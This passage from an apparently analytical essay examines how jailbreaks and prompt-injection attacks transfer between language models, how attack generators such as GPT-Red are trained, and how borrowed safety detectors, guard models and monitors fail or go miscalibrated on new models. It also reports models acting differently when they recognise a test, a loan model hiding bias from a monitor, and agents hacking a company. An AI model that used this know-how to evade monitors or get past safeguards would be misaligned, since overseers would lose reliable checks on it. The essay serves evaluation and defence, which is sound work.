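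Their argument uses the same kind of rotated copy that shows why a copied probe fails. The copy gives the same output as the original for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But if an attacker adds the same vector δ to both models' internal activations, the original's output changes by w·δ and the copy's by w·Qδ, where w holds the original's output weights and Q rotates the copy's activations back into the original's.

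If Q is a random rotation and δ is the most damaging vector of its size for the original model, typically only about 1% of the effect carries over in 4,096 dimensions, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction.

Gupta and colleagues' experiments mostly fit this account. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Changes to the pixels that fooled one classifier often fooled the others, but changes to the internal layers rarely did. In language models, attacks made of vectors instead of words almost never worked on a second model, even when both models used vectors of the same length. However, image jailbreaks transferred between vision-language models whose internal image vectors were closely aligned.

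The argument explains why text attacks can transfer, but not which models they will transfer to, because real models don't give identical outputs for every input. When Gupta and colleagues fitted text attacks to two vision-language models at a time and tried them on 14 others, the success rate of a single attack ranged from 0% to 100% across targets. It tended to be higher on targets built from the same family of language models, but sharing the vision component made little difference.

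*Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities*, a later version of the paper, attributes the success of text attacks to a shared tokeniser. That can only be part of the reason, since some text attacks transfer between model families with different tokenisers.

### Similar models have similar weaknesses

In *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, Angell and colleagues looked for a way to predict which pairs of models would be vulnerable to the same attacks. They applied 33 kinds of jailbreak to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts. Twenty open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with between 500 million and 70 billion parameters, answered each prompt ten times. A language model scored every reply from 0 to 1 for how much harmful help it gave.

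An attack's strength on the source model was its average score over the ten replies. The attack succeeded on the target model if at least one of the ten replies there scored 0.5 or higher.

To measure how similar two models were, the researchers ran both on 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's activations four-fifths of the way through its layers. For each model, they then listed every prompt's 100 nearest neighbours, meaning the other prompts with the closest activations. The similarity score is the number of neighbours that appear on both models' lists divided by the number that appear on either. If the two lists share 60 neighbours for every prompt, the score is 60/140, or 0.43. Few pairs scored above 0.5.

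This is a version of the nearest-neighbour measure used in the debate about whether models converge on the same representations. The prompts were harmless, so a high score can't simply mean that two models refuse the same requests.

The researchers then calculated an AUC for each pair, the chance that a successful attack on the target had been stronger on the source than a failed one. Pairs with very similar representations never had a low AUC, while less similar pairs had both low and high ones. The relationship between similarity and AUC was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters.

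A high AUC means that an attack's strength on the source predicts whether it will work on the target, but the AUC can be high even when few attacks work. If only ten attacks work on a well-defended target and they are the ten strongest on the source, the AUC is 1. Similar models also often come from the same developer and have had similar safety training, which could explain the correlation even if representations in general play no role.

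Angell and colleagues therefore made models more similar on purpose. In one of three experiments, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B to imitate the replies of Google's Gemma-2-27B to 52,000 harmless instructions. They mixed in Qwen's own refusals of harmful requests so that it would keep refusing them. The training data included none of Gemma's responses to harmful requests.

The similarity score rose from 0.28 to 0.42 in one experiment and by 0.10 to 0.12 in the other two. Jailbreaks that were strong on the imitating model then worked better on the model it imitated. This held for both the fixed collection of attacks and new ones that the researchers fitted to the imitating model.

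The experiment is good evidence that imitation increases transfer, but weaker evidence that it does so by making the models' representations more similar. Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off, while transfer followed a different pattern. Imitation also changed which attacks counted as strong, and it may have changed other things, such as how the model phrases its replies. The experiment used only three pairs of models, each trained once. The researchers nevertheless conclude that similarity is the cause. In the first version of the paper, they wrote that the added similarity "causally improves" transfer, and in the later abstract they still describe transfer as a consequence of aligned representations.

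They also found that jailbreaks transfer far more often when they give the model a persona than when they hide the request in a cipher. They think natural-language jailbreaks exploit what models have in common, while ciphers depend on the quirks of one model. Ciphers may also transfer less often for the simpler reason that a model can't obey a request it can't decode.

Jailbreaks also transfer better when one model is fine-tuned from the other. *One Leak Away* (2025) reports that the original model's activations can be used to predict, with about 75% accuracy, whether a jailbreak will work on the fine-tuned version.

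Whether an attack transfers depends on how easily the target's refusals can be weakened, as well as on how similar the two models are. Similarity alone can't explain why attacks transfer better in one direction than the other, because a similarity score is the same in both directions. *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models* (Ball, Hasrati et al., 2025) studied attacks that add short, nonsensical text to a prompt. Attacks built on Llama-3.2-1B worked better on Qwen2.5-3B, which is easier to jailbreak, than attacks built on Qwen did on Llama. Attacks were also more likely to transfer if they strongly weakened the target's internal signal for refusal, and if the original request produced only a weak signal.

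### Why a generator should travel better

When an attack fails, a generator can write a different one, while a fixed attack leaves the evaluator with little to work with. If each new attempt has an independent 5% chance of working, the chance that at least one of ten works is about 40%. A generator that also receives the target's responses can build on attempts that nearly worked, so only its general skill at finding weaknesses needs to transfer to the new model.

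The largest published example is GPT-Red, an OpenAI model that mainly writes prompt injections. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues described it in *GPT-Red* (July 2026). They started from GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, rewarding the attacker for making a defending model misbehave and the defenders for resisting and finishing their original task. This took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning behind OpenAI's recent commercial models.

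Experiments during its development show why access to the target matters. With the same number of queries, an attacker that could revise its attempts after seeing the results succeeded more often than one that made independent attempts. In an early training run against nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on others. The generator had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender, and the attacks it found were no more universal than attacks from 2023.

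Attackers trained against a single defender often settled on a narrow set of tactics. Attackers trained against defenders that were not being trained themselves did well against those defenders but worse against other models. Wallace and colleagues therefore trained GPT-Red against a variety of defenders, including past OpenAI models up to GPT-5.5.

They then tested GPT-Red outside its training conditions. In scenarios from a 2025 public competition, with GPT-5.1 as the defender, it succeeded far more often than the human contestants. In an unfamiliar test setup, it attacked a coding agent based on GPT-5.4 mini and solved more of the hard tasks than GPT-5.5 did. It also attacked an agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three of its goals, including cutting the price of an expensive item to 50 cents.

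Wallace and colleagues tested attacks from GPT-Red's training on GPT versions it had not trained against, and the models they name in their other tests are also OpenAI's. Another company, Andon Labs, built the vending machine they tested, but they don't identify the model that ran it. Their stated aim was a generator that could attack new OpenAI models. The results show that GPT-Red can handle new tasks and new versions of GPT, but not that it would work on Claude or Gemini.

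### From OpenAI's models to five other developers'

Yin, Jin and colleagues ran the missing test in *Climbing the Hill* (September 2026). They trained a much smaller generator, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, only against OpenAI models, ending with GPT-5.6 Terra, and tested it on six models it had never attacked. In each of the 560 test cases, an agent reads a malicious instruction while doing an ordinary task. The last column gives the share of cases in which at least one of ten attacks worked.

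| Target | Developer | Fixed attack, one try | Trained generator, one try | Trained generator, ten tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | 0.0% | 21.4% | 47.3% |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | Meta | 0.0% | 14.2% | 35.5% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | Z.ai | 0.0% | 7.7% | 22.3% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Google | 0.0% | 6.6% | 21.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | DeepSeek | 0.0% | 71.4% | 95.4% |
| Qwen3.6-27B with extra defensive training | Alibaba, modified by researchers | 3.6% | 49.0% | 87.1% |

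Before training, the same generator scored 0% on five of these models and 0.2% on Muse Spark, even with ten tries. Training against OpenAI's models evidently made it better at attacking other developers' models too. It did about as well on GPT-6 Luna as on GPT-5.6 Terra, its last training target, where it succeeded in 45% of cases.

The generator didn't adapt to the six models in this test, since it wrote its ten attacks from the same kind of instructions for every target and got no feedback. The figures therefore measure only what it had already learned. A generator that could query each target might do better.

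In some cases, the generator transferred less well to new tasks than to a new model. Its training tasks all involved the code-sharing site GitHub. On GPT-6 Luna, it succeeded in 80% of the GitHub cases but only 15% of the shopping cases. This uneven success also explains why ten tries succeeded in only 47% of cases. If every attack had the same 21.4% chance of working, ten tries would succeed in 91%.

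Yin and colleagues then trained the generator further against Muse Spark 1.2, which raised its ten-try success rate on that model from 36% to 82%. Its success rate on the newer Muse Spark 1.3 also rose, from 22% to 74%, though it had not been trained against that version. Meta had reported that version 1.3 was better at resisting prompt injections.

An attack generator that only occasionally succeeds on a new model can still be a useful starting point, because it can learn from those successes. Without any, it would get no signal about what to change.

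### A failed attack proves much less than a successful one

An attack that makes a model leak private data shows that the model has a weakness, even if the attack was built for a different model. If the attack fails, the model may be robust, or the attack may not suit it.

Yin and colleagues' results on GPT-5.6 Luna show that a model can withstand one attack generator and still be vulnerable to another. A generator trained with an earlier method had no success in 5,600 attempts, ten for each of 560 cases, so its true success rate on such cases is unlikely to be much above 0.05%. But the generator they later used on the six unseen models succeeded against Luna on the same cases in 70% of single attempts, and in 94% of cases within ten tries. The earlier generator had trained directly against Luna, so access to a target doesn't guarantee that a generator will learn to attack it.

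A flaw in the test can also make a model look robust. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B at NVIDIA to write attacks for any goal described in ordinary language. On goals not seen in training, the best-performing version raised the average success rate from 21% to 38%. But on some of these goals, every generator scored 0%. The step that turned goals into detailed instructions had changed them so much that the automatic detectors checked for something different from what the generators had been instructed to produce.

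A reported attack success is strong evidence only if the reply was judged correctly. Angell and colleagues found that weaker judge models often counted harmless replies as successes because they weren't refusals, which inflates estimates of transfer. An attack that succeeds on the model alone may also fail on the finished product, because the developer may have added filters. Wallace and colleagues warn that, for this reason, some of their own figures are higher than a real attacker would achieve.

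Results also depend on how many replies are tested per prompt. In Angell and colleagues' data, almost one in five prompts received both the lowest and the highest possible score across ten replies from the same model. A test that takes one reply per prompt could record many of these prompts as failures.

### What this does to rankings of developers

Attack success rates depend partly on how well the attacks suit each model, so a table of them is only partly a ranking of how safe different developers' models are. If Yin and colleagues had used only the fixed attack, five of their six models would have tied at 0%. With the trained generator, the same five ranged from 22% to 95%.

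The second set of figures isn't a fair ranking either, because the generator had trained only against OpenAI models. Muse Spark 1.2 looks safer than GPT-6 Luna, at 36% against 47%, but its figure was 82% after the generator trained further against it. The generator had no such extra training against GPT-6 Luna, so these figures don't show which model is safer.

Adapting an attack to each target model can shrink the differences between models, even if their ranking stays the same. Zymet, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming*, compared a method that learned from its results with one that did not, using 10,000 attempts on each model.

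| Target | Success without adapting | Success with adapting |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25% | 57% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18% | 56% |
| Llama-3-70B | 9% | 45% |

Without adaptation, Mistral-7B seems almost three times as vulnerable as Llama-3-70B, but with adaptation it is only about a quarter more vulnerable. Llama-3.3-70B is then almost level with Mistral-7B. Part of the remaining difference could come from the judge, Meta's Llama Guard 2. In the comparison of nine guard models, its scores varied with the model that wrote the replies.

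When a developer tests competitors' models with its own attack generator, the comparison can be biased for or against the developer's models. The generator was developed by attacking those models, which can make them look worse than models it has never attacked. But the developer's newest model may look better because it was trained to resist that generator.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red. When Wallace and colleagues tested the model with GPT-Red in the competition scenarios, fewer than 4% of the attacks worked. It also resisted all the human-written attacks from the competition, so it had learned more than how to recognise GPT-Red's style. Yet Yin and colleagues' generator succeeded in 70% of single attempts on GPT-5.6 Luna and 18% on GPT-5.6 Terra. The tests differ, and the model versions may too, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, the success rate of under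 4% doesn't apply to prompt injections against GPT-5.6 models in general.

Open-weight developers may be at a further disadvantage in rankings that use fixed attacks. Anyone can tailor an attack to an open-weight model, and such attacks tend to work better on related models. A closed model might score better partly because nobody outside the company could build attacks on it directly.

An evaluator can make the comparison fairer by giving the generator the same number of queries and the same amount of training to adapt to each target. The resulting attacks may still suit some targets better than others, so each success rate is best read as a minimum for what a capable attacker could achieve under the same conditions. The 95% success rate against DeepSeek V4 Flash is strong evidence of a serious weakness. The 22% rate against Gemini 3.6 Flash also shows a weakness, but a generator trained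 against Gemini might also reach 95%.

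## Testing a borrowed detector before relying on it

An evaluator who moves a detector to another developer's model can usually collect thousands of that model's replies, but few or none with labels saying which are bad. The evaluator can use unlabelled replies to check whether the detector's inputs or scores have changed, but needs labelled replies from the new model to measure how many bad ones the detector now misses.

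### What unlabelled replies can show

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a limit on how much worse a classifier can get when its data change. If ε_S(h) is the error rate of a detector h on the source data and ε_T(h) is its error rate on the target data, then

ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½d + λ

The target error is at most the source error, plus half a measured difference between the two datasets, plus the combined error of the best single rule for both.

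Any two rules of the same type as the detector, such as two linear probes, disagree at some rate on each dataset. The number d is twice the largest gap between those two rates across all such pairs. An evaluator can estimate d without labels by training a classifier to tell source cases from target cases. The more accurate the classifier, the larger d is. If the best such classifier is right 75% of the time, ½d is 0.5.

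The last term, λ, is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that any one rule of that type can achieve, and it depends on the target's labels. Suppose the source model can answer some hazardous questions but replies "I do not know the answer", while the target model gives the same reply because it can't answer them. The texts are identical, so d is zero. But every reply is a lie from the source and honest from the target, so any rule's two error rates add up to 1. That makes λ equal to 1, which can't be detected from unlabelled text.

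The bound is also too loose to certify a detector. When ½d is 0.5, it allows an error rate above 50%. The full version adds a term for limited data. For a linear probe on 4,096 numbers, reducing that term to 0.1 would take about 260 million unlabelled cases from each dataset.

The bound assumes that both datasets contain the same kind of input. Text meets this condition, but raw activations from two models don't until someone maps one set into the other's coordinates. If the map loses information, λ can increase.

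### Two targets with the same scores

Scores from the target model have the same limitation as its text. In the example below, a detector catches 80% of bad cases on the source model and flags 10% of good ones. On target A, the only change is that bad cases are less common. On target B, bad cases are as common as on the source model, but 60% of them get the same scores as good cases.

| Model | Bad cases | Detection | False alarms | Share of all cases flagged | Share of all cases misclassified |
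|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 50% | 80% | 10% | 45% | 15% |
| Target A | 20% | 80% | 10% | 24% | 12% |
| Target B | 50% | 38% | 10% | 24% | 36% |

The two targets produce exactly the same distribution of scores, so no analysis of unlabelled scores can tell them apart. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved more generally, in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, that nobody can work out a classifier's accuracy on the target from labelled source data and unlabelled target data without assumptions about how the data changed.

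They also proposed a way to estimate target error that often works well in practice. It sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source cases below it equals the classifier's error rate on the source data. The predicted target error is the share of target cases below the same threshold. Across a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. But it would give the same estimate for targets A and B, so it must be wrong about at least one of them.

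### How many labelled cases are enough

False alarms are easier to measure than missed detections. If only one ordinary case in 10,000 is bad, a random sample of 3,000 will probably contain no bad cases, so the evaluator can treat the whole sample as benign and check by hand only those the detector flags.

If a detector's false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing no alarms in n independent benign cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when n ≈ 3/p, which medical researchers call the rule of three. Seeing no alarms in 300 cases supports a rate below about 1% at 95% confidence, and supporting a rate below 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases with no alarms. The cases must be independent, so 3,000 variations on 50 templates provide much less evidence.

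The evaluator must also fix the threshold before the test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) keeps separate data for developing a guard, certifying it and measuring the final result. An evaluator who tries ten thresholds on the same benign cases and keeps one with no alarms has had ten chances to pass by luck. A simple correction divides the 5% by ten, which raises the required number of benign cases from 3,000 to about 5,300.

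Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, shows that a small test with no failures reveals little about rare events. Getting no harmful replies to 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench benchmark, is about 14 times as likely if the true rate of harmful replies is 0.5% as if it is 1%, but only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%.

Measuring a detection rate requires known bad cases, which are usually scarce. If a detector catches 27 of 30, the estimated rate is 90%, but the exact (Clopper–Pearson) 95% interval runs from roughly 73% to 98%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the detector would catch 27 or more only 2.5% of the time, and if it were at the upper end, catching 27 or fewer would be equally rare. Catching 270 of 300 would narrow the interval to about 86% to 93%.

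Automatic labels from a judge model can reduce the number of human labels needed to estimate a detector's error rate. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) discusses one technique, prediction-powered inference, which uses a small human-labelled sample to correct the estimate from the automatic labels. Suppose the detector is wrong on 6% of 10,000 replies according to the judge's labels. People also label a random 500 of those replies, and on these the detector's error rate is 7% by the judge's labels and 5% by the human labels. Subtracting the two-point difference from 6% gives an estimate of 4%. The human-labelled sample must come from the target model, because the judge may make different mistakes on other models' text.

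### When almost every alarm is false

A detector with good error rates can still be impractical if bad cases are rare. Suppose one case in 10,000 is bad, and the detector catches 90% of bad cases with a 1% false-alarm rate. In a million cases, 100 are bad and the detector catches 90 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 good cases, so fewer than 1% of the cases it flags are bad.

For half the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%. Supporting a claim that the rate is that low would require testing the detector on about 33,000 benign cases without a single false alarm.

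Published tests rarely resemble this situation. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) reviewed 11 evaluations of detectors that read records of agents' tool use, and attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. In the paper's own tests, a detector with an AUC of 0.879 raised about 12 false alarms for every correct one when 2% of sessions were attacks. The share of alarms that were correct ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when only the mix of harmless sessions changed.

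In one test, detectors trained on synthetic sessions written by a Llama model did no better than chance on recorded sessions of agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, with AUCs of 0.47 to 0.52. One design reached 0.996 when trained and tested on the recorded sessions. The tools and attacks changed along with the models, so the failure can't be attributed to the models alone. Comparing the tools in the two sets of sessions, which requires no labels, would have given a warning, since about 70% of the recorded sessions used no tool that appeared in the training data.

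AlignmentCheck, a language model given written instructions but not trained on either dataset, did much better, with an AUC of 0.930. But when running on a Llama model and using its standard decision rule, fewer than 10% of its alarms would be for real attacks at a 2% attack rate.

Raising the threshold doesn't always lower the false-alarm rate enough. Pramod and colleagues point out that if 3% of harmless cases get the highest possible score, every threshold that flags anything has a false-alarm rate of at least 3%. An evaluator can check for this with ordinary traffic before looking for any bad cases.

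### Rescaling the scores

When a borrowed detector ranks cases well but all its scores have shifted, a new threshold may be enough. If people read its scores as probabilities, the scores themselves need correcting.

Temperature scaling adjusts a guard model's probabilities with a single number, T. The model computes a raw score for "safe" and another for "unsafe", and the difference z between them determines the probability, 1/(1 + e^(−z/T)). A difference of 4 gives 98% when T = 1 and 88% when T = 2. The evaluator chooses the T that makes the correct labels most probable on a labelled sample. Changing T doesn't reorder the cases or move any of them across 50%, so temperature scaling can fix overconfidence but can't recover a missed case.

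The labelled sample should come from the target model, but such a sample often doesn't exist. Liu and colleagues fitted the temperature T for nine guard models on XSTest prompts and applied it to other datasets. On model replies, the average calibration error fell for eight of the nine guards, though by at most 3.3 percentage points. The error rose from 11.4% to 14.5% for MD-Judge, which had been the best calibrated.

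They also tried contextual calibration, which needs no labels. It has the guard judge a blank text and corrects the guard's other answers for any bias this reveals. This slightly reduced the average error on prompts for five of six guards. On replies, it made seven of nine guards worse and nearly tripled MD-Judge's error, to 33.3%.

### Shift alarms

A shift alarm warns that a detector's scores no longer look the way they did at calibration. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested alarms on two small text classifiers, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma.

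The alarm compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with a stored reference set of scores from ordinary prompts. For every possible score, it computes the share of each set at or below that score, then takes the largest gap between the two shares, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. If 95% of the reference scores but only 60% of the recent ones are at or below 0.5, the largest gap is at least 35 percentage points. The alarm goes off when the gap is larger than chance normally produces.

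Leong ran 800 tests in which the prompts suddenly changed, for example to paraphrased harmful requests or known jailbreaks. In 87% of them, the alarm went off after the change and did not go off on a matching stream with no change. With the shorter window, the alarm took about 40 prompts on average to go off. These changes were easy to detect because the stream switched from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. The tests did not measure whether the alarm detects a fall in accuracy.

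One experiment suggests that an alarm based on a classifier's scores can miss the most serious failures. Leong tested 22 attacks that made one classifier score harmful prompts as safe. The classifier's alarm missed them in 38 of 40 runs because the harmful prompts' scores looked like those of ordinary prompts. Target B in the earlier example would go unnoticed for the same reason if its detector had been calibrated on harmless traffic and bad cases were rare.

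False alarms are also likely when an evaluator borrows the reference set. The false-alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4% on a more varied mix of harmless prompts. Recalibrating on a representative sample of that mix reduced it to 2.6%.

### Letting the detector abstain

Conformal prediction lets a classifier abstain when its prediction is uncertain. The evaluator runs the classifier on labelled cases, records the probability it assigns to each correct label, and sets a cutoff so that about 90% of these probabilities are above it. For a new case, the classifier keeps every label whose probability is above the cutoff, and abstains if it keeps both "safe" and "unsafe" or neither. If new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones, the classifier will keep the correct label at least 90% of the time, a share called coverage.

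The coverage guarantee no longer holds when the data change. Leong tried to restore coverage by giving more weight to calibration cases that resembled the new ones. The table shows coverage for paraphrased harmful prompts.

| Classifier | Before the change | After, uncorrected | After, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 91% | 39.5% | 78.5% |
| Text-Moderation | 88% | 36.5% | 37% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 89% | 17.5% | 19% |
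| ShieldGemma | 91.5% | 19% | 19.5% |

The correction broke down for three of the four classifiers on all three kinds of change that Leong tested. To set the weights, a second classifier estimates how much each calibration case resembles the new data. It had hundreds or thousands of numbers per case but only 500 cases, so it could separate the calibration cases from the new data perfectly. Every calibration case then got the same minimum weight, which is equivalent to no weighting, and the method gave no error message. Even for DeBERTa, where the weights didn't collapse completely, the correction added only two points of coverage on adversarial attacks.

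Reducing each case to 32 numbers beforehand raised Llama Guard's coverage on a set of known jailbreaks from 55.5% to 88.5%, and ShieldGemma's from 69% to 89.5%. Leong did not check whether this fix restored coverage for the other changes. The calibration prompts were also all harmless and the new ones all harmful, and this kind of weighting isn't designed to handle that change. Leong did not measure how often the classifiers abstained, so some of the recovered coverage may have come from keeping both labels more often.

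Moving to another developer's model could easily cause the same collapse, since the two models' outputs may be just as easy to tell apart. An evaluator can detect the collapse by checking whether the weights are all equal.

Conformal prediction can also give a warning without labels for the new data. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) calibrated language models on one set of network traffic and tested them on another. In all 12 tests, they ruled out every possible label for at least 96% of cases, which should be rare when the data haven't changed. But their accuracy on the new data ranged from 0.6% to 78%, so the warning did not indicate how much the change had hurt accuracy.

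### Finding bad cases without the developer's help

To test a detector of dangerous or toxic replies, an outside evaluator can run an attack generator on the target model and have people label the replies. These replies come from the target, so they are fair examples of how it words harmful answers, but they over-represent the requests and tactics that the generator is good at.

Deception is much harder to label. Smith and colleagues examine several possible sources of labelled cases and find problems with each.

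A model may recognise a role-play prompt as a test. When the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Pro who was most likely to have written prompts from the MASK honesty benchmark, it often answered "an AI safety researcher". It rarely gave that answer for prompts from real applications.

A model's written reasoning gives clearer labels, since the model sometimes states there that it intends to deceive. But a test set labelled this way counts a deceptive response as honest if the reasoning doesn't mention the deception. A detector that only recognises mentions of deception would then get a perfect score.

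If the target model's weights are open, the evaluator can train a flaw into a copy, although the training method affects how easy the flaw is to find. Training also shapes what a model does more directly than what it believes. Smith and colleagues discuss a model trained to assess loan applications, which was rewarded for favouring certain nationalities and penalised for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe applicants from other countries more critically. This could be a deliberate plan to fool the monitor or just a writing habit, and the evaluator can't tell which from the text alone.

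Incidents from ordinary use avoid the staging, but they are rare and have many possible explanations.

If a detector catches 27 of 30 staged lies, the confidence interval of 73% to 98% applies only to similar staged lies. Testing three thousand more would narrow the interval but would not show how well the detector catches lies the model chose to tell. A poor result on staged lies is also ambiguous. Smith and colleagues note that a detector could work perfectly on strategic deception and still miss lies that the model tells as a trained reflex, because the two may have little in common inside the model.

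## What outside evaluators can run, and on which models

The number of these checks an outside evaluator can run depends on what the developer lets them see. The table lists the tools each kind of access allows.

| What the evaluator has | Tools this makes possible |
|---|---|
| Text only | Guard models, monitors, auditing agents that chat with the model, attack generators |
| Output probabilities | Perplexity differencing, probes that read the probabilities |
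| Activations | New probes trained on the target, translated probes, activation readers with an adapter |
| Weights | Activation readers built from a copy of the target, copies with implanted flaws, attacks that use gradients, weight scanners |
| Base model and training history | Comparisons with an earlier version, searches of the training data for the source of a flaw |

Output probabilities also let evaluators run ordinary tests with fewer replies. If a model has a 0.1% chance of answering "yes" to a dangerous question, an evaluator who sees only text will get about one "yes" in 1,000 tries, while one who sees the probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single reply.

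*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) treats information about training as separate from access to the model, because a company can publish weights while keeping its training data secret. It also reports that outsiders often get only text, at the developer's discretion.

### Is text enough?

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors can't test an AI system rigorously if they can only send it prompts and see its outputs. Nobody can try more than a tiny share of the possible prompts, so an auditor finds only the flaws that their prompts bring out. The auditor also can't study the parts of a product separately, so they may not be able to tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it. A developer that knows the test can also train its model to pass without fixing the underlying flaw.

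One of their examples is an auditor who wants to know whether a model panders to users' politics. With text alone, the auditor can only collect conversations in which the model didn't pander. It would be stronger evidence if no classifier could tell from the model's activations whether the user was conservative or liberal. But a classifier can also fail because the auditor chose a bad layer or bad training data.

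*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) partly defends text-only audits. It calls black-box access the necessary minimum and asks when an auditor needs more. Text-only tests show how the actual system behaves, carry less risk for the developer, and don't depend on the model's internals. That independence is very important for comparing developers, because an evaluator can send the same prompts to every model.

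Experiments with planted flaws give mixed evidence on whether outside evaluators need more than text access. Tools that use only text did best on AuditBench but failed in AISI's sandbagging game. Deeper access seems most valuable when a model may be behaving well only because it recognises a test.

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3, which a public API doesn't allow. The rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2% when they removed remarks about being tested, and fell from 24.5% to 18.6% when they inserted such remarks.

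Reading a model's written reasoning may not be enough to tell whether it recognises a test, either. In Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, the written reasoning showed awareness of the test 0.8% of the time, while probes and an activation reader found signs of unspoken awareness 6.5% of the time. The 6.5% figure is only as reliable as those tools. If one company's model recognises tests more often than another's, comparing their behaviour in tests will make the first model look better than it should.

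### Deeper access without handing over the weights

Developers worry about leaks, and even output probabilities can reveal trade secrets such as a model's width, the number of values in its final activation. The model computes its next-token scores by multiplying that activation by a fixed matrix. If the activation has 4,096 values, the model can produce at most 4,096 linearly independent lists of scores, however many tokens its vocabulary has. Someone who collects 5,000 full lists can therefore work out the width. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the risks of deeper access.

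Casper and colleagues propose "de facto white-box access", in which auditors run their own code on a model but can't copy its parameters. They also discuss giving auditors a mock version of the model to develop tests on, which the developer then runs on the real model.

Probes suit this arrangement well because an evaluator could send labelled prompts and training code, and would need only the scores back, not the activations. But the evaluator would have to trust the developer to run the code on the right model. Cryptographic proofs could remove the need for trust, although Charnock and colleagues think such tools must become more efficient before anyone can rely on them at scale.

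Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* that a held-out test set loses its value if the developer sees it. Secure access therefore has to hide the test from the developer as well as the model from the evaluator.

Another option is for outside evaluators to work on site, as nuclear inspectors do. According to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), frontier AI companies committed in September 2026 to giving outside evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach will produce meaningful oversight.

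A month earlier, the non-profit evaluator METR investigated an incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked another company. Its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), gives an idea of what on-site work involves. Three researchers worked at OpenAI for six days and got what they needed because OpenAI cooperated. The original plan was for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts after they noted gaps in the first set.

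Outside evaluators are often as short of time as they are of access. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators had one week each with Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. A week is enough to run an existing guard model or attack generator, but it leaves little time to collect labelled replies, fit a probe and check its threshold.

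### An open Chinese model and a closed rival

TechInformed reports that Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, has released the weights of its Kimi K3 model. Moonshot has since released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro as well. The table compares what an evaluator could do with the weights of a model like these and with only public API access to a rival company's closed model.

| Task | Downloadable Kimi model | Closed rival |
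|---|---|---|
| Label replies with a guard model | Yes | Yes |
| Read the written reasoning | In full | Only if the developer shows it |
| Attack the model | With gradients or a generator | With a generator, within the API's limits |
| Train a probe on it | Yes | No |
| Build an activation reader | Yes, at high cost | No |
| Implant a flaw to test a detector | Yes | Only if the developer offers fine-tuning |
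| Compare its weights with its base model's | Only if the base model is public | No |
| Trace a flaw to the training data | No | No |

An evaluator studying the Kimi model has little reason to translate someone else's probe, because they can reuse its training method and labelled prompts, record Kimi's activations and train a new probe. The remaining difficulty is finding labelled examples of Kimi's own misbehaviour.

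NVIDIA lists its Blackwell chips as the supported hardware for Kimi K3, and training an activation reader that starts as a copy of such a model would probably be expensive. A small university group could probably afford a probe but not this kind of reader.

A model's downloadable weights do not include its training history. NVIDIA's page lists the size of Kimi K3's training data as undisclosed. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain some of Kimi K3's test results. An evaluator would like to know whether Kimi K3 was trained to imitate another model, because experiments by Angell and colleagues suggest that attacks built on an imitating model work better on the model it imitates.

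Open weights also give evaluators more to test, because anyone can fine-tune the model. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples undid most of a model's safety training. Evaluators therefore have to test the model both as released and after someone has removed its refusals.

The evaluator tests the closed model as a whole product. Charnock and colleagues warn that the product's safeguards can hide the model's capabilities, and that request limits can leave too few results for reliable statistics. The evaluator can use Kimi's weights to build attacks and then try them on the closed model, but failed attacks would be only weak evidence that the closed model is safe.

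### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

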